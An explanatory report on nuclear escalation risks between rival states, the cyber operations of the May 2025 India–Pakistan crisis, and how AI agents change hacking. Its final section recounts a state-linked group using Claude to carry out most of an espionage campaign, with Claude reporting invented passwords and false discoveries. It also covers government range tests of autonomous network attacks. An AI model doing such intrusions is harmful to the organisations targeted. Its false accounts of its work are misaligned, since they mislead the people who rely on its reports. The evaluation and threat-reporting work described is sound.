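# How AI Cyber Capabilities Could Change Escalation Between Nuclear-Armed Rivals

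## Nuclear deterrence, crises and cyber operations

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of them are rivals with active disputes, such as India and Pakistan, India and China, the United States and China, and the United States and Russia. States like these also break into one another's computers, in peacetime and in war, to spy or do damage. AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps, use tools and act on computers for long periods with little human direction, can now do much of this work. Whether they make a crisis between nuclear rivals more dangerous depends mostly on what already restrains such rivals and on how they sometimes escalate further than they intend.

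### Deterrence and escalation

A state deters an opponent by persuading it that an attack would not be worthwhile. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. India's nuclear doctrine is an unusually clear example. In the summary published by the Prime Minister's Office (2003), India promises "massive" retaliation for any nuclear first strike, intended to inflict unacceptable damage. Deterrence by denial aims to convince the opponent that an attack would fail, for example through missile defences, buried silos and computer networks that are hard to break into. Punishment suits a state that cannot keep attackers out, but it works only if the state can still strike back after an attack and knows who attacked it.

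Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict, or its spread to new targets or kinds of force, that at least one side regards as significant. Strategists call a rise in intensity vertical escalation (for example, from shelling to air strikes) and a spread horizontal escalation (for example, a second front, or a blackout in a city far from the fighting). The two sides may disagree about what is significant. An intrusion that the attacker considers routine spying may look to the victim like the start of a war.

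Escalation can also be deliberate or inadvertent. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, India bombed a target near Balakot, inside Pakistan. This escalation was deliberate because Indian leaders knew they were going a step further. Escalation is inadvertent when one side does not expect the other to see its act as crossing a line. In *Night of Murder*, an essay on the 2019 crisis, Jeffrey Lewis recalls that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, learned thirty years later that Soviet nuclear weapons had already been in Cuba. McNamara thought he understood the Soviet Union's limits, but an American invasion would almost certainly have drawn a nuclear reply.

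Missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead make this kind of mistake easier. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Russia, China, India and Pakistan all field them. A state under attack from such a missile cannot tell which warhead it carries, and a state that destroys one in a conventional war may inadvertently attack its enemy's nuclear force. According to Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, Pakistan faced this problem in May 2025 because any missile it fired back at India might have looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

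Accidental escalation can start without any decision, through a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. In March 2022 India mistakenly launched a cruise missile that crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. According to the timeline in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, it flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, more than half of that over Pakistan. Pakistani officials said India had not used the military hotline to warn them, and India made no public statement for two days. Pakistan reportedly suspended flights for nearly six hours and put strike aircraft on high alert. The incident happened in a month of low tension, and the matter faded.

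In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) retell a story from the Cuban missile crisis in which a bear got into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for war, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

Rivals have crisis stability when neither sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. They can lose it without anyone wanting a war. If one side keeps its missiles where a surprise attack could destroy them, the other is tempted to attack. The owner, knowing this, is tempted to fire the missiles before losing them, and each side can guess that the other is tempted. Submarines that an enemy cannot find reduce the temptation to strike first, and so does having time to think.

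Trinkunas and Lin argue that new technologies, including cyber tools and AI, add to the pressure in a crisis. Such tools might disable part of a nuclear force without the use of nuclear weapons, and they leave leaders less time to decide, which pushes them towards mental shortcuts. Trinkunas and Lin also allow that the technologies can ease the pressure, for example when spying shows that an opponent is not about to attack. Their argument is about mechanisms, and the war in Ukraine is a partial counterexample. They concede that the use of cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and satellites there has so far not contributed to nuclear escalation.

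### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described an awkward side effect of successful deterrence. If two states can each destroy the other whatever happens, neither can believably threaten all-out nuclear war over a small provocation, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. A border raid or a limited war may then look safer than it would between states unsure how far it might escalate, so such conflicts may become more common.

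Trinkunas and Lin offer the war in Ukraine as a possible case, which they call one interpretation. In their account, Russia invaded, Western states sent advanced weapons, and each side did the other serious harm but was afraid to go as far as using nuclear weapons.

South Asia is harder to fit to the paradox. Pakistan tried to escape it with a doctrine it calls full-spectrum deterrence, under which nuclear weapons were supposed to prevent aggression at every level of conflict. Tasleem thinks this was a false promise, since fear of escalation did not stop India from striking deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. Those strikes are roughly what Snyder's reasoning would predict. But one can also read the region's crises the opposite way. A militant group that operates from Pakistan can attack India partly because India hesitates to send an army across the border, and India hesitates because nuclear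 war looks possible.

The difference matters for cyber operations, which are among the smallest attacks one state can make on another. If Snyder is right, a government that hacks its rival feels safe because nobody would start a nuclear war over it. On the opposite reading, it feels safe because its rival is afraid that retaliation could escalate, so its safety depends on a real danger of escalation.

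### What cyber operations do

A cyber operation is unauthorised action in or against computer systems. News reports use "cyber attack" for acts with very different consequences, so it helps to separate them by purpose.

| Purpose | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying a defence ministry's email | Nothing breaks, but the spy keeps what the spy has read |
| Disruption | Flooding a bank's website with traffic so that customers cannot reach it | Yes: service returns when the flood stops |
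| Destruction | Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, discovered in 2010 | No: the owner must replace broken machines, and wiped data comes back only from a backup |
| Pre-positioning | Gaining hidden access to a power company's control system in peacetime, to disrupt it later | Yes, since nothing has happened yet, though the owner may never be sure of having removed all of it |

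Leaders have more ways to avoid escalation when the effects of a cyberattack are reversible. A government whose websites went down for an afternoon can let the matter drop, and an attacker who can restore a service can offer to do so in return for a concession. Neither option exists after an attack that wrecks a turbine.

Cyber espionage and preparation for a cyberattack look alike at first. Someone who finds an intruder in the network of an air-defence radar cannot easily tell whether the intruder is reading the data or preparing to switch the radar off, because the same access allows both. As with a dual-capable missile, the victim has to guess the purpose, and in a crisis the cautious guess is to assume the worst.

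States have also begun to combine cyber operations with bombing. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged doing so against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and in Venezuela in January 2026. India and Pakistan did so for the first time in May 2025, according to SIPRI, as reported in Asia Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

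### The rival pairs

The arsenals differ greatly in size. These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
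| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |

The small deployed figures for China and India are the least reliable, and Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to both. Governments are also publishing less information. New START, the treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

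The United States and Russia hold almost 86 per cent of the world's warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on high alert. Neither promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and in November 2024 Russia appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might. The distance between them gives them a little time, since a land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to cross it, although one fired on a low path from a submarine could arrive in about ten.

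China has long pledged no first use and repeated the pledge in November 2025. Its stockpile is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. Changes in how China operates its nuclear forces may matter more than their growth. It used to keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, but the US Defense Department now believes it is preparing to launch on warning. This means firing before incoming missiles land, which depends on sensors and computers being right. The department believes China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and pass an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes.

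India and China also share a disputed border, where soldiers on both sides died in 2020. India increasingly builds missiles that can reach all of China. But both states pledge no first use and keep most of their warheads in storage, so a border clash would have to escalate further before either side used nuclear weapons.

### What sets India and Pakistan apart

India and Pakistan are so close that their leaders would have almost no time to respond to a missile launch. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flight times as short as 300 seconds between likely launch sites and targets in the two countries. They found that radars or infrared satellites would, at best, give enough warning to confirm that the signal was genuine, leaving leaders no time to consult. Any response launched before the missile hit would have to be automatic, and an automatic response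 to a false alarm would start a nuclear war by accident. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would take about seven minutes to reach New Delhi and India's Pralay under six to reach Islamabad, and doubts that either prime minister would hear of a launch before the missile arrived.

Neither country runs its forces that way, though. Pakistan stores its warheads separately, and a former director of its weapons complex said in 2013 that each was kept in three or four parts at three or four sites until needed. India has also long kept most of its warheads separate from their launchers, although it may now send a few to sea on a submarine. In forces like these, a false alarm would start a rush to assemble weapons, which is dangerous but slower than a launch. But the delay also tempts the other side to strike first. Lewis thinks India might feel compelled to hit Pakistan's launchers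 in their garrisons, or its leaders, before the missiles could disperse. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, whom he cites, see signs of Indian interest in such pre-emption, but many Indian experts say they misread the evidence.

The two countries' declared policies also conflict. India's stated policy was still no first use in June 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). The 2003 summary allows a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack but doesn't mention computers. Pakistan was vague about first use for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the authority in charge of its nuclear weapons, said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), traces the reasoning to "cold start", an alleged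 Indian plan to push eight or nine brigades into Pakistan within two to four days, too fast and too limited to trigger a nuclear response. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres, which could be used against such a force on the battlefield. Kidwai claims that weapons of this kind have ruled out serious Indian military operations, which is a form of deterrence by denial.

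India's doctrine, however, promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere, which would include a tank column on Pakistani soil. Pakistan's posture makes most sense if an Indian prime minister would not destroy Pakistani cities over a column of tanks, expecting to lose Indian cities in return. India's doctrine makes sense only if Pakistan believes the prime minister would.

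Crises also recur, and they tend to begin with non-state actors. A militant group based in Pakistan carried out the 2019 bombing in Kashmir. After India's strike on Balakot, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet, captured the pilot and convened its nuclear authority. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, later said he had been ready to fire missiles if the pilot was not returned. Pakistani officials said they would have fired back three times as many. The May 2025 fighting also followed an attack in Kashmir, at Pahalgam.

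### Three claims about AI

The argument that AI makes such confrontations more dangerous rests on three claims. One is that AI attack tools shorten crises, because too many intrusions arrive too quickly for officials to make sense of them. This matters only if leaders feel they must respond as fast as they are attacked, and a government can usually wait out a cyber attack, unlike a missile.

AI tools could also blur responsibility. Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, which means working out who is behind an operation and deciding whether to say so. If many more people can mount a competent attack, the list of suspects grows, though perhaps not by much if victims mostly identify attackers by something other than their skill.

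The last claim is that AI strengthens proxies, non-state actors whose operations serve a state that directs, supports or tolerates them. Attacks by militants with disputed ties to Pakistan have led to fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, more than once. The fear is that hackers with capable AI agents could also provoke such fighting, at lower cost and without crossing the border.

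## Cyber operations in the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. Meanwhile, hackers on both sides attacked websites, spied on officials and boasted about their operations. They hardly used AI agents, but the crisis provides the best record so far of what hackers do while two nuclear-armed states are firing at each other.

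### The rivalry before 2025

India and Pakistan have been hacking each other for about two decades, according to *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, a commentary by Sameer Patil for the British defence think tank RUSI. The first attackers were mostly patriotic volunteers, such as the Pakistan Cyber Army, who replaced web pages with slogans, often around cricket matches and the two countries' independence days, 14 and 15 August. They wanted attention and did little damage.

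Spying became more important later. The best-known group is APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, which researchers tie to Pakistan. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a capable group that pursues the same targets for years. According to MP-IDSA's *Digital War*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, APT36 has been active since 2013. It imitates Indian government websites and tricks officials and soldiers into installing software that copies their files. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, names SideWinder and Patchwork as groups thought to be backed by the Indian state.

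Pakistan's army inaugurated a cyber division in 2018, and India set up its Defence Cyber Agency in 2019. In 2024 India announced a joint military doctrine that covers attack as well as defence. Pakistan has not published an equivalent, but its 2021 cyber security policy treats a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an act of aggression. The cyberattack that Pakistan later claimed to have carried out on the Indian power grid would meet that definition.

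### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the fighting. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Because India had responded with force after attacks in 2016 and 2019, most observers expected it to strike and disagreed only about the form and size of the strike.

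On 7 May India hit nine sites that it linked to militants. Two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in Pakistan's Punjab heartland, where India had not struck so deep since the 1971 war. India avoided Pakistani military targets, but Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Both sides then used drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May, which the United States helped arrange. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died.

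Most of the record of cyber operations comes from security companies. NSFOCUS's *Two Battlegrounds* lists denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk traffic) that the Chinese firm detected with its own monitoring system. Radware's *Escalating Hacktivist Attacks Amidst India-Pakistan Tensions* (2025) instead counts such attacks that hackers claimed to have launched, and SOCRadar's *Reflections of the India–Pakistan Kashmir Escalation on the Cyber World* (2025) gives dates for several more of their announcements. The start date for the APT36 campaign comes from Seqrite, part of the Indian antivirus company Quick Heal, as reported by ETtech (2025).

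| Date in 2025 | Military and diplomatic events | Cyber events |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | | APT36 begins a new espionage campaign |
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam | |
| 23–24 April | India suspends a water-sharing treaty; Pakistan closes its airspace to India | A three-hour flood hits websites of an Indian state telecoms company |
| 25–28 April | Troops exchange fire in Kashmir | Floods surge, hitting India's identity-card authority and Pakistan's emergency services, among others |
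| 29 April | | Pakistani hackers claim attacks on Indian army school websites |
| 2–5 May | Each country restricts the other's trade or shipping | A 31-minute flood hits the public website of India's grid company; a Pakistani group claims breaches of military-linked sites |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites; Pakistan shoots down Indian aircraft | Hackers' claims peak at seven an hour |
| 8–9 May | Drone and missile attacks | Rumours spread of a cyberattack on Indian cash machines |
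| 10 May | More missile strikes, then the ceasefire | Pakistani media report that a cyberattack has disabled 70% of India's grid; India denies it |
| 12 May | Senior officers talk by hotline | Pakistani media carry the military's claim of successful cyber operations; police in Maharashtra announce 1.5 million attacks on India |

APT36 started its campaign before the crisis, but it had run similar ones for twelve years, so the timing does not suggest that its hackers knew about the Pahalgam attack in advance. They seem to have continued their routine spying and used the attack as bait once it was in the news. The hacktivists were reacting to events, and their claims peaked at about 9:30 p.m. on 7 May, some twenty hours after the Indian missiles landed. No military move in the public record was a response to a hack.

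### What the hackers achieved

Most of the denial-of-service attacks on NSFOCUS's list lasted between about twenty minutes and an hour. NSFOCUS noted that a few sites, including that of Pakistan's commerce ministry, were still unreachable on 7 May, but they may not have been damaged. India's stock exchanges had just blocked visitors from abroad as a precaution, and a site that does this appears offline to foreign observers.

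The confirmed website defacements hit minor targets, such as a town council in Maharashtra and a defence nursing college in Jalandhar. According to the fact-checking site BOOM, the security firm CloudSEK examined more than 100 attacks claimed by pro-Pakistan groups and found that most of the claims were misleading or exaggerated. Outages often lasted less than five minutes, according to CRN India's *India-Pakistan cyber conflict*. A group called DieNet claimed to have taken 247 gigabytes from the Indian government's computing centre, but the threat-intelligence company Silobreaker puts the actual amount at 1.5 gigabytes of files that were already public. Data supposedly stolen from India's Election Commission came from a 2023 leak.

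The Indian Cyber Force, a pro-India hacking group, said it had taken 150 gigabytes of data from Pakistan's tax authority and broken into more than 1,000 surveillance cameras, and it published some of the footage. Pytlak treats the tax leak as real, while Silobreaker calls it alleged. If it was real, it probably did more lasting harm than any of the denial-of-service floods, because nobody can undo a leak. Analysts have published far fewer checks of pro-India claims than of pro-Pakistan ones, so it is harder to tell which of the claimed attacks on Pakistan were real.

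APT36 was a more serious threat to India than the hacktivists were, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacktivist Attacks on India Overstated Amid APT36 Espionage Threat*. After the Pahalgam attack, the group sent Indian officials and defence staff documents that claimed to be about the killings. MP-IDSA, writing soon after the ceasefire, knew of no evidence that these documents had led to a breach.

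### The claimed blackout

Early on 10 May, as the two air forces attacked each other's bases, Aaj English TV's *Pakistani cyberattack cripples 70% of India’s power grid* reported that vast regions of India had lost power. Pakistan Observer attributed the claim to sources in the security forces. Profit's *Several sensitive Indian online domains targeted in cyberattack, including BJP websites* repeated the 70% figure but said nobody had independently verified it. The same day, the Indian government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), listed the story as false.

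After the ceasefire, Pakistan's military said that it had carried out cyber operations to "temporarily cripple and degrade critical infrastructure and services" used by Indian forces, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan Army announces conclusion of Operation Bunyanum Marsoos* (2025). The military gave no figure and did not mention electricity. On 15 May, unnamed security sources said that hackers had briefly cut power to about 80% of Indian consumers, according to The Express Tribune's *Security sources reveal details of Pakistan's massive cyberattack against India* (2025). They gave counts of disconnected power lines in several states, but no evidence that an outsider could check. A year later, the head of Pakistan's air force, Zaheer Ahmed Babar Sidhu, said publicly that his cyber force had caused "massive power disruption in different Indian states", according to Arab News' *Pakistan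 air chief says cyberattacks disrupted Indian power, communications during 2025 conflict* (2026).

The larger blackout claims are almost certainly false. A blackout affecting 80 per cent of India's consumers would have been obvious to something like a billion people. India's power minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, later said hackers had attacked the power system 200,000 times over eight to ten days and failed every time, NDTV reported. A short local failure is harder to rule out, because India would have had reasons to hide one and Pakistan reasons to exaggerate it. The only related attack that NSFOCUS detected was the 2 May traffic flood against the grid company's public website, which did not affect the grid.

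### False reports and forged videos

Both countries' media also spread other false claims. On 8 May Indian television channels announced that Karachi's port had been destroyed and Islamabad captured, according to Global Voices, an international news site. Pakistani accounts shared a photograph of a Sukhoi jet that had crashed in 2014 as proof that Pakistan had just shot one down. A viral message warned Indians that a Pakistani cyberattack would close cash machines for two or three days. The State Bank of India said its machines were working, according to the fact-checkers at Factly. MP-IDSA counted more than 60 official Indian fact-checks in five days.

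Some of the fakes were deepfakes, videos forged with AI. One showed India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and another showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. In May 2026, the Indian government disowned one in which its defence secretary appeared to confirm that Pakistan had jammed Indian systems on the last day of the fighting, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks digitally altered video claiming Pakistan jammed India’s systems last year* (2026).

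Some fakes are easier for a government to check than others. An Indian minister who hears that the grid is down can telephone the grid operator. A video of an enemy general announcing an attack is harder to check, and waiting may seem risky. The known deepfakes of May 2025 were less dangerous than such a video, since the one of Chaudhry was about losses that had supposedly already happened. Nobody has shown that any fake changed a military decision.

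Officials could also limit rumours by showing evidence early. In 2019 the Indian government claimed to have killed 300 militants at Balakot, but satellite pictures then showed the buildings still standing. In 2025 Indian officials showed images of the damage right after the strikes. Fact-checkers interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* thought this had satisfied Indian audiences, who at first felt less need to invent evidence.

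### Counting the attacks

The most quoted figure comes from Maharashtra Cyber, the cyber unit of one Indian state. The unit blamed seven groups for about 1.5 million attacks after Pahalgam (15 lakh, in Indian counting), of which 150, or one in 10,000, succeeded, according to The Tribune's *Pakistan-allied hackers launched 15 lakh cyber attacks on Indian websites*. The police had earlier given a figure of more than a million, according to CAPS (2025), an Indian air-power institute.

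The unit's count included malware, floods of requests, defacements and false satellite-navigation signals, but the press accounts do not explain what it counted as one attack. A flood of millions of requests, or an automated scan that tests thousands of computers in minutes, could be counted as one attack or a great many.

Other counts suggest that each event counted was very small. India's national computer emergency team recorded 2.94 million incidents in the whole of 2025, according to a security company's report covered by Telangana Today (2026). If the two agencies were counting the same thing, seven groups would have caused half a year's worth of incidents in three weeks. Quick Heal's *Over 650 Cyberattacks Target India Amid ‘Operation Sindoor’ Strikes* (2025) reports that Seqrite found only about 650 incidents between 7 and 10 May.

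| Who counted | Figure | What they counted | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra Cyber | 1.5 million, 150 successful | Attempts of many kinds, over about three weeks | Credit for defences that held |
| India's power minister | 200,000, none successful | Attempts on the power system, over 8–10 days | Showing that the grid is safe |
| Seqrite | Over 650 | Incidents, 7–10 May | Sells security software |
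| Radware | 256 | Floods that hackers claimed against India, 1 January to 7 May | Sells protection against floods; the hackers want to look strong |
| NSFOCUS | Up more than 500% (India) and 700% (Pakistan) | Targets hit by floods, as of 26 April | Sells security services |

The percentages have also been misleading. NSFOCUS counted the targets that floods had hit by 26 April, eleven days before India's strikes. ThaiCERT's *CERT-In Issues Urgent Warning as Hacktivists Launch Cyber Onslaught Against Indian Systems* (2025), an alert from Thailand's cyber agency, presented the percentages as a rise in "cyberattacks" of every kind. The Sunday Guardian's *Op Sindoor*, an Indian newspaper article, applied them to the whole period up to 10 May. NSFOCUS also did not publish the starting number, so the percentages do not show how many targets were hit. If floods normally hit five targets a day, for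 example, a rise of 500% would mean thirty a day.

Some of the apparent wartime surge in attacks may have been ordinary activity. In early 2025, Radware counted the most claimed attacks on India in January, when there was no crisis. Many of the groups were based in Bangladesh and had been attacking Indian sites for years.

Silobreaker misreported Maharashtra's figure of 1.5 million attacks as 1.5 million targeted websites. The 150 successful attacks are a better guide to the harm than the total, and the ones that officials named were small.

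### Did the hacking make the fighting worse?

Patil, writing for RUSI, concludes that the cyber hostilities "did not contribute to the military escalation". The timeline supports him. The Pahalgam attack was reason enough for India to strike, and Pakistan's missiles and drones followed air strikes on its territory. Patil's commentary favours India throughout, and he calls India's conduct "measured". His conclusion is more credible because he might be expected to blame Pakistani hackers for making things worse.

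Pytlak is more worried, but mainly about the next crisis. Media on both sides reported cyber operations as part of the fighting, which she calls "a departure from the past" for two governments that have usually been cautious about public accusations. Neither government has published rules on what evidence it needs before naming a culprit. She argues that a government that blames its rival too early may face domestic pressure to retaliate, and that the worst case would be a mistaken accusation over an attack on or near a nuclear site. She warns that open use of cyber operations and hasty blame "could set a dangerous precedent".

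Rabia Akhtar argues in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, written days after the ceasefire, that the risk of miscalculation multiplies as both sides experiment with drones, precision missiles and cyber tools. Her example of how quickly a crisis could spiral is the air battle of 7 May, in which she counts more than 120 aircraft. She does not describe a hack that nearly caused a similar escalation.

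Patil could be right about 2025 and Pytlak about what follows. Patil also expects that cyberattacks and deepfakes could help trigger a future crisis, perhaps through sabotage by a militant group. They differ mostly on how much the openness matters. In 2025 it did little harm, partly because Pakistan's military made its official claim only after the ceasefire. India said nothing had happened, and later praised its defenders. Both governments could call the result a success, and neither had to retaliate.

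India's denial worked because there was no blackout. India could not have denied a real one, and if Pakistan had claimed responsibility for it while missiles were still flying, Indian leaders would have found it much harder not to respond.

### What remains unknown

The public record consists of attacks that hackers boasted about, that took a website down or that a security firm caught, so it would leave out successful spying. Someone who had broken into a defence ministry's network or gained a hidden foothold in an air-defence system would have kept quiet, and the victim might have too. Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, said in May 2026 that his country's intelligence agencies had known "almost everything" about India's moves in advance. He may have been exaggerating, and any such knowledge could have come from human agents, intercepted calls or hacked computers.

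The record also does not show what leaders believed at the time. Clary finds that the two sides sometimes surprised each other, and that each probably saw some of the other's responses as escalation rather than proportionate retaliation. A suspected intrusion may have contributed to one of those misreadings. Patil could not have known whether one did, because he had no access to the meetings where leaders made their decisions.

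AI appears in the record mainly as forged video. Hacktivists used free, easy-to-run flooding tools, and APT36 used a program it had long relied on. None of the firms that tracked the hacking reported an AI agent carrying out an intrusion. Pytlak's article opens with the growing role of AI in South Asian combat, but none of her hacking examples involve it. People without AI agents launched hundreds of small attacks within days, few of which did any harm.

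### Since the ceasefire

The hacking eased after 10 May and DieNet said it would stop, although Maharashtra Cyber was still seeing attacks from Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Morocco and the Middle East. Relations between the governments remained bad. Bhatnagar (2026), in *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan*, described trust as low in June 2026. In October, after remarks by India's defence minister, Pakistan's foreign ministry promised a forceful response to any attack (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression*, 2026). The following month Munir Akram, in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026), accused India of creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

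No reports of renewed fighting on the scale of May 2025 had emerged by late November 2026. Indian officials described a lull in militant activity in Kashmir, but one feared that Pakistan's army would raise tensions with India to distract people from its unpopularity at home (Nanjappa, 2026, *Pakistan Army's domestic troubles may push it into a misadventure against India*).

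## What AI agents change in the cost, speed and skill of hacking

In May 2025, hackers could use AI mainly as an adviser. They could ask a chatbot to explain an error message or draft a convincing email, but they had to do the hacking themselves, so an attack could go no faster than the person at the keyboard. An AI agent does the hacking itself after a person picks a target, and that person checks its progress now and then.

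In a crisis, AI agents could change how much labour and time a state needs for an intrusion, how many targets its hackers can work on at once, and how much skill they need. The evidence is better for some of these changes than for others.

### A spying campaign under human supervision

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found a group using its coding agent to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group, labelled GTG-1002, as Chinese and state-sponsored, but the company published no evidence for this attribution. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

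Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. It based this partly on Claude's speed, which peaked at several operations a second, faster than anyone can work by hand. Claude also read far more than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen data rather than explaining things to a person.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes.

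Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. A spy can tolerate that delay, but the consequences could be much worse if a military planner believed an agent's false report that it had broken into an enemy radar network.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure deserves some caution. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it sells Claude to the defenders it was warning. The percentage also depends on how one counts work. An agent that tries a thousand passwords does nearly all the work if one counts attempts, even if a person makes every difficult choice. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a state's hackers would have broken into without AI, given more time.

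### What the UK's tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on the same hacking problems, so its results are easier to compare. One of its measures is the length of task a model can finish, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

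In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is dropped from the data. METR, a research non-profit, finds a similar rate for ordinary software work.

Two models released in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

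AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site.

| Simulated target | Reported | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
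| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results have large caveats. The models started inside the network, so they did not have to break in. The networks were small and undefended, tripping an alarm had no consequences, and The Last Ones was built with a route to the goal. But AISI limited the computing available for each attempt, which probably made the models look weaker than they were.

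Some of these caveats don't apply to Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no attack route that its designers planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through it in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

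AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also still had no security team watching. A real company might notice an intruder and cut it off, but none of AISI's published ranges measures how often that would happen.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still took the result seriously. Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

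*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found a large improvement: the model's average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, which Irregular calls "Elite".

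### Labour and money

Agents clearly save more on labour than on anything else. If GTG-1002's operators did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as much. In practice the saving would be smaller, because people still had to choose targets and check Claude's claims.

Computing is cheap by comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt at one of the ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost an estimated $46 and $1.19 respectively. These are prices per attempt, and none of the four models typically finished The Last Ones. Even a dozen failed attempts at $85 each would cost about $1,000, which is not much for 20 hours of an expert's work.

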